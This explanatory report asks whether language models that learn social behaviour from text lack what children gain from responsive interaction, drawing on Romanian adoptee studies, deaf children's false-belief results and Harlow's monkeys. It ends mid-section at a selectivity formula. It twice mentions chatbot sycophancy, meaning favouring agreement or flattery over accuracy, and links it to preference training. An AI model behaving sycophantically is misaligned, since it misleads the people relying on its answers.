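# Does learning social behaviour from text, without interaction, leave systematic gaps?

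## What the question means and how it can be tested

Large language models, the text-producing programs that most people know as chatbots, learn most of what they can do by predicting the next word in very large collections of writing. Children learn to deal with people by interacting with people who respond to them. The question is whether learning from text leaves predictable gaps in a model's social behaviour, and whether research on children who went without responsive company helps to find them.

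Writers often make the comparison using an extreme case, children who grew up with little or no human contact. In January 2024 the journalist John Last, in *What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI*, compared language models with Victor of Aveyron, a boy of perhaps twelve who turned up in the woods of southern France in the late 1790s, apparently untouched by human society. Jean Marc Gaspard Itard tutored him for years but never got him to speak. Last also discusses Genie, whom the Los Angeles authorities found in 1970, aged 13. She had been almost totally isolated since she was 20 months old, and she never acquired grammar. Last sees a symmetry between Victor, who had a mind but no language, and the chatbot, which in his view has language but no mind. He also retells a story by Ted Chiang in which digital creatures turn feral when their owners leave them alone.

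Feral children are a poor place to start, although the comparison with language models has an understandable appeal. Nobody may raise a child in isolation as an experiment, so people rely heavily on the few recorded cases, and language models look like a new learner that has gone through something similar. But Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2022) argue in *Revisiting the Case for ‘Feral’ Humans* that the surviving descriptions generally do not allow useful inferences about these children's language deficits or their causes. Victor of Aveyron also lacked nearly everything at once, including any speech to overhear, whereas a language model has had more language than any human being.

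A closer human parallel is a child who constantly hears speech but never gets a reply. *Large Language Models* (2023) reports an argument from Bisk and colleagues that children cannot learn a language just by listening to the radio, so we should not expect a model to learn one just from internet text. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares training a model to sitting a baby in front of a browser that shows random web pages all day. An essay in Nautilus says that chatbots learn from linguistic data, while children learn from people who use language.

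### Interaction and exposure

In reciprocal interaction, each party's behaviour depends on what the other has just done, so the learner can observe the consequences of their own acts. Exposure means watching, hearing or reading others' behaviour without being able to affect it.

*Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008) reports an experiment that compared reciprocal interaction with exposure. The researchers told mothers of infants aged nine and a half months when to speak. In the interaction group, mothers answered their babies' babbling at once with a vowel or a simple word. In the exposure group, infants heard their mothers' speech at moments unrelated to their babbling; *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes this speech as recordings out of step with the infant. The infants in the interaction group quickly reshaped their babbling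 around the sound patterns in their mothers' speech, and the others did not. The experiment shows that the timing of speech can matter as well as the speech itself, but it was short and covered only speech sounds, so it leaves open how much exposure can teach over years.

The psychiatrist Leonhard Schilbach (2014), in *On the relationship of online and offline social cognition*, proposed a tighter comparison. One person exchanges glances with a virtual character whose gaze responds to theirs. Researchers record the character and replay the recording to someone else. The second person sees the same material but cannot affect it, so any systematic difference between people in the two conditions comes from taking part in the interaction.

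### Theory of mind

Much of the evidence on both children and models concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there.

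The best-known test of this ability began with a story about a boy called Maxi, retold in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi does not know the chocolate was moved. A child who relies on their own knowledge of where the chocolate is will say green. A false-belief task is any test like this one, which shows whether someone can predict what a person will do when that person's belief is no longer true.

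The psychologists Wimmer and Perner, who published the original results in 1983, gave each child two such stories. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this. According to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, only about 20% of the 4–6-year-olds' errors were accompanied by a failure to remember where the object had first been. Later work found the same shift from failing to passing all over the world, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still disagree about whether infants have some grasp of false belief.

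The Maxi task measures only literal theory of mind, the ability to answer correctly when asked what Maxi believes or will do. It doesn't measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour well to what he believes, for instance by telling him about the green cupboard before he starts looking.

### How a language model learns

Developers train a model in stages, and the stages differ in how far they resemble interaction.

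In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. The openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. After each prediction, the training program supplies the token that really came next, whatever the model predicted. This is called teacher forcing, as explained in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A wrong prediction changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but not the text. Pretraining therefore gives constant feedback without any interaction, and it counts as exposure in the strictest sense. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

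Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example prompts with the responses a model should give. People write some of these examples and larger models generate others. One collection, WildChat, holds over a million real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. This material has the form of a conversation, but the model is still learning to reproduce fixed text, and nothing it produces can change what the user says next.

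Preference training moves a model towards responses that raters or a learned reward prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce what that second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the second model and learns from the compared responses directly. Often a stronger AI model does the judging instead of people. Under RLHF the model's own output does have a consequence, but the consequence is usually a score. No partner misunderstands the response, takes offence at it or asks what it meant. (Preference training is also a leading suspect for sycophancy, the favouring of agreement or flattery over accuracy.)

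Interactive training uses exchanges in which the model's own turns change what its partner does next. In *Playpen* (2025), for example, a pretrained model learns by playing conversational games, in what the developers call an approximation of social interaction. Ordinary chatbot use doesn't count as interactive training because, although examples in the conversation can shift the model's answers, its parameters don't change unless a developer later trains on the record.

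Only a base model fits the description "learned from text without interaction". The assistants people talk to have also been through post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, so a fault in one may come from any stage of training. Even base models no longer fit the description exactly. Ettinger and colleagues describe a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

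Text is also a record of other people's interactions. Letters, interviews, forum quarrels and the dialogue in novels all show one person responding to another. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) deals with small models trained on conversations between children and their caregivers. It criticises the common practice of cutting these conversations into isolated sentences, because this removes the communicative context. A model trained on whole conversations has plenty of material on how one turn depends on another, but all the turns are other people's. The question is therefore narrower than the feral-child comparison suggests: what does a learner get from taking part in interactions that it cannot get from records of other people's?

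### What counts as a gap

A systematic gap is a shortfall in social behaviour that recurs in the same direction across learners and can be traced to what their learning lacked. Both conditions are necessary because other failures can look similar on a test.

Random error is the easiest to rule out because its direction varies between attempts and between models, so averaging reduces it.

A wrong pattern learned from text is harder to distinguish from a gap, since it can also recur across models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 openly available models on 192 versions of the false-belief task. In half of them, the main character watches the object being moved and so holds a true belief. When the question used the word "thinks" ("Alex thinks the book is in the..."), models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The largest model whose training the researchers traced was right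 on 98% of the false-belief items with "thinks", but on only 35% of the true-belief items with the same wording. They think the likely explanation is that people tend to write "she thinks" when she may be mistaken, so the word makes a model more likely to give the answer that contradicts reality. This failure is systematic, but it probably comes from a regularity in the writing, and a lack of interaction isn't needed to explain it.

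The third possibility is that the ability is present but the test doesn't show it. Bloom and German (2000) point out that a child who knows that beliefs can be false may still fail the task, because the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where the character *will* look, not where she *should*. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, raise the same worry about models. Suppose a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A model that predicts that someone looking at it will expect chocolate may be failing to reason about transparent plastic rather than about beliefs. People also do worse on such altered items.

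Passing a test does not rule out a gap, just as failing one does not establish a gap. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that when a team led by Fabricius added a third box to the Maxi story, young children split their answers evenly between the two boxes that did not hold the chocolate. With only two boxes, some children can evidently pass by avoiding the box that holds the chocolate, with no idea of what Maxi believes.

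### The argument and the four tests

The case for a gap rests on four premises:

1. Humans deprived of reciprocal interaction develop lasting social deficits.
2. Missing interaction is the cause, rather than something else lost along with it.
3. Language models learn social behaviour without reciprocal interaction.
4. Neither the volume of text nor later training makes up for its absence.

The second premise is much harder to establish than the first, because the children in institutional studies often lacked more than responsive care. The third holds for pretraining but becomes doubtful at some point in post-training. The amount of text that models train on is a reason to doubt the fourth. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) puts the input of today's large models at about 10 trillion words, and suggests that the extra signals children get from interaction may explain part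 of why children need far fewer. If so, interaction could just be an efficient way to learn things that enough text also teaches, in which case the fourth premise would fail.

The argument also relies on an unstated inference from children to models. *Large Language Models* discusses the objection that the two learn so differently that we can learn nothing from models about how children acquire language. The same objection applies in reverse, because if the two have little in common, the first two premises could be true and still imply nothing about models. The evidence on models therefore has to pass four tests of its own: selectivity, persistence with more text, repair by interaction, and timing.

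The deficit is selective if it is confined to what interaction teaches. It could plausibly appear in conversational grounding, where speakers check and establish that they understand each other. If a model does equally badly at grounding and at non-social tasks of similar difficulty, its weakness is general, and there is no reason to attribute it to a lack of interaction.

The deficit should also persist as the amount of training text grows. If it shrinks steadily, the model lacked text rather than interaction. This is hard to check because developers tend to enlarge the model and its training data together, and because the result depends on the measure. Among the models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, larger ones did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so a researcher who tested only false beliefs would have seen only improvement.

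Testing whether interaction repairs a gap comes closest to showing that a lack of interaction caused it, provided the experiment has the right control. Improvement alone is not enough, because interactive training might only bring out an ability the model already had, or supply examples that would have worked equally well as reading matter. Schilbach's replay suggests a control in which researchers would train one copy of a model in live exchanges and another on the transcripts of those exchanges. Only better performance by the first copy would be evidence that interaction itself helps.

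Timing matters if early interaction does something that the same amount of later interaction cannot. This test is the most closely tied to the comparison with children. If a model met the other three tests but not this one, its deficit would still come from missing interaction, but developers could correct it at any point in training, and the "lasting" in the first premise would not apply to machines. Current practice provides little evidence either way, because developers nearly always add interaction late, after trillions of tokens of text.

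## What children raised without responsive care lack, and what they do not

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that humans deprived of reciprocal interaction develop lasting social deficits, comes from children who began life in Romanian institutions. Two research teams followed such children into adulthood, with proper comparison groups. Their results support the premise for some kinds of social behaviour but not others. The second premise, that missing interaction causes the deficits, has weaker support.

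### The two Romanian studies

The English and Romanian Adoptees study is a natural experiment. After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell, British families adopted children from Romania, and researchers recruited 165 of them, who had reached the UK between two weeks and 43 months of age. 144 had come from institutions and 21 straight from their homes. The comparison group was 52 children born in the UK and adopted there before six months of age. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) describes institutions with extremely poor hygiene, too little food and little personalised care. The adoptive families were mostly well-off, stable and supportive.

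The children entered the institutions at an average age of 0.34 months, or about ten days, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*. Most disabilities don't show that early, and when the children left depended largely on when the regime fell, so earlier problems are unlikely to explain why some stayed longer. The researchers assessed the children at 6, 11, 15 and 22–25 years. They divided the Romanian group into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent more.

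The Bucharest Early Intervention Project has the stronger design because it assigned children at random. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers drew names from a hat to place half of 136 children from six Bucharest institutions, aged 6 to 31 months (22 on average), with foster families they had found and trained. The other half stayed in usual care. The researchers compared both groups with 72 children growing up with their own parents in the same city.

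The researchers did not interfere when children in usual care later got the chance to leave, and many left. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by the age of about 12, children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution. Comparing the children by their original group therefore probably understates the effect of family care.

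### Beliefs, pretence and faces

*False belief and emotion understanding in post-institutionalized children* compares how 40 children adopted from institutions abroad, 40 adopted from foster care abroad and 40 living with their birth parents did on a false-belief task. Tarullo and Gunnar (2005), in *Institutional Rearing and Deficits in Social Relatedness*, describe it as the same kind of task as the Maxi story. Most children do better than chance by four or five, but almost half of the institution-adopted group scored below chance at six or seven. As a group they did worse than the birth children even after the researchers allowed for verbal ability. The foster-care group scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. The contrast between institution and foster care would show whether the institution itself was responsible, but with only 40 children in each group,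 the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

The difficulty seems to persist. In *Do Theory of Mind and Executive Function Deficits Underlie the Adverse Outcomes*, Colvert, Rutter and colleagues (2008) tested the Romanian adoptees at 11 with Strange Stories, a harder task about what characters in a story think and feel. The adoptees did worse than the UK group, and the gap was larger for those who had spent over six months in an institution. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* found that teenagers in institutional care were less willing than others to excuse someone who had caused harm by accident, and that this reluctance was associated with weaker theory of mind.

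It is less clear whether any of this is specifically social. Colvert and colleagues also found that the adoptees did worse on the Stroop task, which requires people to suppress an automatic response. A child doing a false-belief task must similarly suppress their own knowledge of where the object is. Tarullo and Gunnar accept that poor self-control of this kind could explain both the failed tests and some of the awkward behaviour.

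In a study described in *A Systematic Review of the Relationship Between Maltreatment and Mentalization*, 56.3% of maltreated children showed an understanding of false belief, compared with 71.3% of other children from similarly poor families. Benarous, Guilé and colleagues (2015), in *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*, found less consistent results on other tasks. Maltreatment includes abuse as well as neglect, and abused children do get reactions to what they do. Failing a false-belief task is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that a child lacked interaction.

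At age four, the Romanian adoptees engaged in less pretend play and role play than the UK adoptees, and differences in cognitive and verbal ability did not explain the gap. Children adopted before six months showed the same deficit as those adopted between six and 24 months, although on most other measures the early group resembled the UK children. Tarullo and Gunnar also report delays in joint attention, the coordination of one's attention with someone else's, among children who had spent at least a year in Eastern European institutions. These children were especially slow to start such episodes, for example by getting an adult to look at something. If this finding from one study holds up, it is close to what a lack of responsive partners should produce, since a child whose bids for attention go unanswered has little reason to keep making them.

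Children raised without responsive care have some difficulty recognising emotion in faces, but the deficit is comparatively mild and narrow. In the study of 120 children, differences in understanding emotion disappeared once the researchers allowed for verbal ability. In another, institution-reared children had trouble with happy, sad and fearful faces but did as well as other children with angry ones. Moulson and colleagues showed children from the Bucharest project faces that changed gradually from neutral to extreme expressions, a method that picks up small deficits. *Effects of Early Neglect Experience on Recognition and Processing of Facial Expressions* summarises their finding that the institutionalised children were less sensitive to happy faces at an average age of 9.7 and still needed a stronger expression to identify one at 12.

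### Friendliness towards strangers

The most distinctive result of institutional care is an excess of social behaviour called disinhibited social engagement, in which a child approaches strangers indiscriminately and disregards ordinary social boundaries. *Social competencies of children with disinhibited social engagement disorder* (Davidson, Islam and colleagues, 2024) explains that a diagnosis of the disorder also requires a history of severe neglect or other maltreatment. The adoptees study measured the pattern with three interview questions, which asked parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, inappropriately intrusive with them, and unaware of social boundaries around them. Researchers counted a symptom only if they judged the evidence definite, and a child with at least two of the three symptoms was over the threshold.

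Tarullo and Gunnar object to the older name, "indiscriminate friendliness", because the children's approaches to strangers are superficial. Psychiatrists used to classify the pattern as a disorder of attachment, but the current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, treats it as a separate condition because it also occurs in children who have formed attachments. In one large Bucharest institution, over half of the young children behaved this way, and whether a child had a favourite caregiver made no difference. In Britain, a substantial number of six-year-old adoptees behaved this way even though they were securely attached to an adoptive parent.

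A poor grasp of other minds does not seem to explain the adoptees' disinhibition either. Colvert and colleagues found that theory of mind helped to account statistically for the adoptees' autism-like features but probably not for their disinhibition. Improving a disinhibited child's performance on false-belief tasks might not change how they behave with strangers.

Tarullo and Gunnar report two explanations from Rutter and O'Connor for this over-friendliness. One is that the brain circuits for forming selective relationships need a minimum of ordinary care to develop, and these children did not get it. The other is that the children have learned to approach any adult because this is a sensible way to get attention where caregivers change several times a day. Only the first is a gap in the sense this report uses, since the second describes successful learning from an unusual environment. The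 language models in the previous section probably learned in a similar way from written English that "she thinks" hints at a mistake. Sycophancy in chatbots may look similar to the children's over-friendliness, but preference training is a more obvious explanation for it.

### Autism-like patterns and other people

Some of the adoptees had marked autistic features, which the psychiatrist Michael Rutter called quasi-autism. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports 28 cases among the 165 adoptees, and all 28 had spent more than six months in an institution. At first the pattern looked unlike ordinary autism. The children were unusually ready to approach people, had relatively few communication problems and had intense, narrow preoccupations. The pattern also seemed to be fading,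 since a quarter of the affected children had lost their autistic-like behaviours by age 11 (*The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder*).

The adult follow-up was less encouraging. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues compared 26 of these children, excluding two with specific biological risk factors, with 75 adoptees who had spent just as long in institutions without developing quasi-autism and 116 who had experienced little or no deprivation. The autistic features persisted. Repetitive behaviour eased somewhat, but communication, which had been an early strength, got worse. As young adults, 59% of the quasi-autism group were unemployed, compared with 26% of the adoptees who had spent as long in institutions and 11% of those with little or no deprivation. Only 57% had ever had a romantic relationship, compared with 86% and 88% of the other two groups.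 Yet the quasi-autism group rated their relationships with their adoptive parents as highly as the others did and were about as satisfied with their lives.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of children with disinhibited social engagement and consistently found problems with peers, but the results on communication skills were mixed. In the Bucharest project, 58% of the children who never showed symptoms of the disorder counted as socially competent at 12, compared with 28% of those diagnosed before 54 months and none of those with symptoms at every assessment. The measure covered seven areas of life, including schoolwork and physical health, so it captured more than social competence. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces the adoptees' emotional problems in adulthood partly to early neurodevelopmental problems that later made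 it harder to find work and keep friends.

### How long the deficits last

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues compared the odds of each problem at every age between adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution and the UK adoptees. The table gives the differences in log odds. Zero means no difference, and each additional 0.7 doubles the odds.

| Problem | Age 6 | Age 11 | Age 15 | Age 22–25 |
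|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism symptoms | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Inattention and overactivity | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| IQ below 80 | 4.4 | 5.4 | no estimate | 0.6 |

The estimates are rough because the groups are small. The adult figure for disinhibition means odds about 12 times as high, but given its standard error, anything from about 2.5 to nearly 60 times is plausible. The pattern is still clear enough: low IQ was the largest difference in childhood and had disappeared by adulthood, while the social problems remained. Inattention and overactivity lasted just as long, however, and are not social skills, so on the test of selectivity the results support the deprivation argument less than the contrast with IQ suggests.

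Of the children with more than six months of deprivation who were followed to adulthood, fifteen, or about a fifth, had none of the problems at any assessment. Eighteen had at least one problem at every assessment, and the rest had problems at some assessments but not others. "Lasting social deficits" is therefore a fair description of the group with long deprivation, but it doesn't reliably predict how any one child in it will do.

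Children who left before six months were mostly indistinguishable from the UK adoptees. Risk was sharply higher among those who left after six months, but each further month added little. This does not establish that a window closes at around six months, because nearly all the children entered an institution soon after birth, so those who left later had also been deprived for longer. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of age at leaving from that of the length of deprivation. Zeanah (2003) hoped that the Bucharest project would answer questions about timing. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that earlier placement in that project was associated with a larger fall in disinhibited symptoms, but the children placed earlier had also spent less time in institutions.

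The adoptees study shows that some 20 years in a good family often failed to undo the effects of one or two bad years at the start. This is decent evidence for a sensitive period, a stretch of development in which experience has effects that later experience cannot fully replace, but it does not identify which early experience matters.

Later care still helps. *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007) reports that children in the Bucharest trial who went to foster families did better cognitively at 42 and 54 months than those who stayed in institutions. Because the children were assigned at random, the difference is an effect of the placement. Disinhibited symptoms fell more slowly than withdrawn, inhibited ones. According to *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, the trial ended when the children were 54 months old and local authorities took over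 supervision of the foster homes, so results from later ages also reflect care that the researchers did not control.

*Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that the British adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special help at school by age 11 improved more afterwards in autism symptoms, disinhibition, attention and IQ. The help was not randomly assigned. Children with the most symptoms tended to get it, and they had the most room to improve, although the association also appeared among only the children with many autism symptoms. If the help did work, the deficits are more repairable than two decades of ordinary family life suggested, but repairing them took more targeted support than ordinary social contact.

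### What else the institutions withheld

*Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* describes frequent malnutrition, minimal social contact, too little caregiving, no toys, and confinement to cots in the Romanian institutions. If a child raised there later misreads strangers, any of these conditions might be the cause.

Megan Gunnar, the psychologist who co-wrote the 2005 review, sorted institutions into levels by what they fail to provide. At the first level, children lack adequate food and health care, stimulation, and relationships. At the second, food and health care are adequate but stimulation and relationships are not. At the third, children lack only a stable, long-term relationship with a caregiver. If a problem appears even at the third level, inadequate food, health care or stimulation is not needed to explain it.

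The Romanian institutions belong at the first level. The main evidence for the third comes from British residential nurseries that Barbara Tizard and her colleagues studied in the 1970s. The children had adequate food, health care and stimulation, but staff were discouraged from forming relationships with individual children (recounted in Kay, Green and Sharma, 2016, *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood*). Some of the children still became indiscriminately sociable, and others withdrawn.

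Reviewers disagree about how badly these children fared in the long run. Tarullo and Gunnar write that among those adopted as toddlers, over-friendliness in a minority was the only lasting difference from children raised by their birth parents. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes a worse outcome, in which IQ recovered but most of the formerly institutionalised children continued to have seriously disturbed attachments. On either account, over-friendliness with strangers remains after allowing for malnutrition, which did not cause it in Tizard's nurseries and probably isn't the whole explanation in Romania.

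But children at the third level lack only a stable partner. Tizard's children had reciprocal interaction, because adults talked to them and answered them, but those adults changed from month to month. Even in Romania, the children had one another. Tarullo and Gunnar cite a study in which institutionalised two- to four-year-olds interacted often with their peers while their social and emotional development lagged. None of Gunnar's levels describes children who have food, speech and familiar faces around them but never get a response.

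### Monkeys fed but alone

The laboratory of the American psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant rhesus monkeys in complete social isolation, but fed and housed them. Nobody would be allowed to do this experiment on children. The monkeys showed no growth failure, and their motor and cognitive functioning was largely normal. The damage was mostly confined to social and emotional behaviour. A lack of company is therefore enough to produce a social deficit in a primate, even when it is fed. Unlike the Romanian children's problems, the monkeys' deficit was selective.

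Tarullo and Gunnar take the contrast to mean that human infants are more sensitive than monkeys to social deprivation, and that it affects every area of their development. They may be right, but the contrast may also arise because the monkeys had enough to eat and the Romanian children did not.

Researchers at first thought the damage was permanent. Suomi and Harlow then housed four males, isolated for their first six months, with younger females who had grown up normally. After six months together, the males' social behaviour resembled that of ordinary monkeys and their repetitive movements had stopped, according to *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*. Novak and Harlow got similar results with monkeys isolated for a full year. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* calls the companions "therapist" monkeys. Four animals is a small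 sample, but the result matters for the tests of repair and timing because late interaction with the right partner reversed a social deficit caused by isolation. The adoptive families in Britain may have offered the wrong kind of practice, or too little of it with other children, though nobody has shown that.

Total isolation is a flawed comparison for learning from text, because an isolated monkey can neither take part in social life nor watch it. Harlow's laboratory also kept infants in wire cages from which they could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them, and these animals developed abnormal behaviour too. Their situation was closer to exposure without interaction, but monkeys that can see and hear each other can also respond to each other, and the cages most clearly deprived them of touch. If the lack of touch caused the abnormal behaviour, the result does not apply to a language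 model, which has never had a body to comfort.

### Responsiveness on its own

One finding from Bucharest concerns interaction more directly. The researchers assessed the children at age 12 for callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of concern for other people's feelings. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but children in usual care were about seven times as likely as foster children to score above the cut-off. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that among boys, the caregiver's responsiveness to the child's distress at 42 months explained part of the benefit of foster care, but the caregiver's warmth did not.

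Responding to distress is reciprocal by definition, since the adult acts because of what the child has just done, whereas warmth can be constant. So this result fits the second premise better than any other from these studies. But it is fragile, because it covers only one outcome in boys, and the researchers assigned homes at random but not responsiveness. Caregivers who responded more may have differed in other ways, or had boys who were easier to comfort.

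The institutional studies therefore support a limited form of the first premise: early deprivation that includes a severe lack of responsive care often leaves lasting social problems. They do not establish the second. They are also a poor comparison for a language model, because the children had bodies, peers and some response from adults but little conversation, while the model had almost unlimited conversation to read but no partner. Because the children had too little of both language and responsive care, the studies cannot show how much of the deficit each accounts for. Many deaf children, by contrast, have attentive parents and mainly lack language.

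## Deaf children and the part language plays in understanding beliefs

More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom sign poorly or not at all, as Peterson and Siegal (2000) report in *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*. A profoundly deaf child in such a family can have affectionate, attentive parents and still reach school age without sharing a language with them. Deaf children whose parents sign have both care and a shared language. Comparing the two groups shows roughly what happens when a child has care but lacks language, which the Romanian studies could not show.

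In research on deaf children, native signers are those with a fluent signer at home, and late signers are those who learn to sign mainly at school. Oral deaf children use speech, usually with the help of hearing aids and some remaining hearing.

Deaf and hearing toddlers seem to receive similar care. Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, cite research that found no significant differences between the two groups in attachment or in how they and their mothers interacted. The families differ in what they can talk about. In a survey that Peterson and Siegal cite, 81% of hearing mothers said they could communicate with their deaf preschooler only about things present at the time. A hearing mother and her deaf son can play with a ball and respond to each other, but she has no easy way to tell him that his father thinks the ball is still in the garden. Deaf preschoolers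 with deaf parents talk about absent things as readily as hearing children do.

Late signers therefore have plenty of reciprocal interaction in their early years, but little of it involves language. They also have little exposure to language, because they cannot follow what the rest of the family say to one another.

### Scores on false-belief tasks

In 1995 Peterson and Siegal gave a version of the Maxi task to 26 deaf Australian children, who were ten and a half on average. Only 35% passed both trials, although most hearing children pass by about five. Two of the 26 had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

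The same researchers followed this up in *Representing Inner Worlds* (1999), using three tasks. Besides predicting where someone would look for a moved object, the children had to say what a newcomer would expect to find in a sweets packet that really held pencils. They also had to say which ribbons a mother doll would bring to match her daughter's yellow dress, when the daughter had changed into another dress while she was away. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, give the results:

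| Group | Children | Average age | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing children | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |
| Oral deaf children | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Autistic children | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |

The late signers and the autistic children did worse than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Deafness alone can't explain the late signers' scores, since the native signers were deaf too and did at least as well as hearing children.

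But these tasks involved a lot of language, and the only check on how well the deaf children signed or spoke was their teachers' ratings. Woolfe and colleagues used pictures instead, along with a proper test of British Sign Language. In one picture, a boy is fishing, and reeds hide the end of his line. The child lifts a flap and finds that the boy has hooked a boot, then chooses one of four pictures to put in the boy's thought bubble. The right answer is a fish. On two such items, 19 native signers with an average age of just under six scored an average of 1.42 out of 2. The 32 late signers were almost a year older but averaged 0.34, about the same as hearing three-year-olds.

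Better signing did not explain the gap. Among 24 children with similar results on the sign language test, the native signers averaged 1.58 and the late signers 0.17. This also matters for the institutional studies, which still found lower false-belief scores after allowing for verbal ability, because two children with the same language skills today may have had very different amounts of conversation in the past.

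The late signers' difficulty also looks selective. Woolfe and colleagues had 39 of the children watch an experimenter photograph a baby doll in a bath and then move the doll to a bed. The children had to pick what the developing photograph would show. Like Maxi's belief, the photograph is out of date, but every child passed. Late signers also did about as well as native signers at sorting cards by a rule that kept changing. The children found both tasks easy, so the tasks could have missed small differences. Peterson and Siegal's earlier experiments are more convincing because hearing three-year-olds did no better than chance on beliefs or photographs, while late signers were at chance only on beliefs. Institution-raised children had trouble with self-control as well as beliefs, so the studies of deaf children are better evidence of a selective deficit.

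Meristo and Surian also suggest that the cause of a child's deafness may matter. Blind children showed delays in theory of mind when their blindness had a neural cause, but not when only the eyeball was damaged. Nobody has properly tested this in deaf children, but Peterson and Siegal report that children who became deaf after birth, through illness or injury to the ear, scored much like those with known or suspected brain damage from before birth.

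### Whether the tasks are fair

Some people think false-belief tasks are a poor guide to what deaf people understand. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, argues that researchers should weigh the scores against observations of the same people in everyday life, where they manage activities that need complex social coordination. He adds that calling them socially impaired may stigmatise them without helping them.

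Good evidence supports his view. Late signers get on normally with their deaf classmates, which sets them apart from many autistic children with the same scores. Meristo and Surian also cite a study of deaf children aged 5 to 12 who failed standard tasks but explained well why a character had acted on a false belief. A child who can explain such an action afterwards must have some grasp of belief, even if they can't predict the action.

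A narrower objection is that late signers misunderstand the question. Hearing three-year-olds do better when the experimenter makes clear that the question is where the character will look *first*, but Woolfe and colleagues point out that this does not significantly help late signers. In their own picture tasks, the children only had to point. A deaf native signer ran the tasks, so the children had no reason to think that a hearing adult knew something they had missed.

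Meristo and colleagues tracked toddlers' eye movements instead of asking them a question. They tested ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, all around two years old and with hearing parents. The toddlers watched a film in which a cat chases a mouse, and the mouse changes its hiding place while the cat is away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first where the cat should expect to find the mouse, and none of the deaf toddlers did. Researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce other findings of this kind in infants, so this result needs confirming with many more children.

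In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence in the brains of 33 children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve of them were first exposed to it between the ages of three months and seven years. Children who started later did worse on a signed test of theory of mind, most clearly in moral judgments. On the test's false-belief questions, late starters did about as well as native signers, with 80% correct compared with 82%. Age of first exposure made no significant difference on a test that used pictures and little language.

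The scans concerned the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that in adults responds especially to stories about what people think. The researchers compared its response to such stories with its response to social stories (two girls play in the same football team) and to stories about physical events. They calculated:

selectivity = 100 × (mental − social) / (mental − physical)

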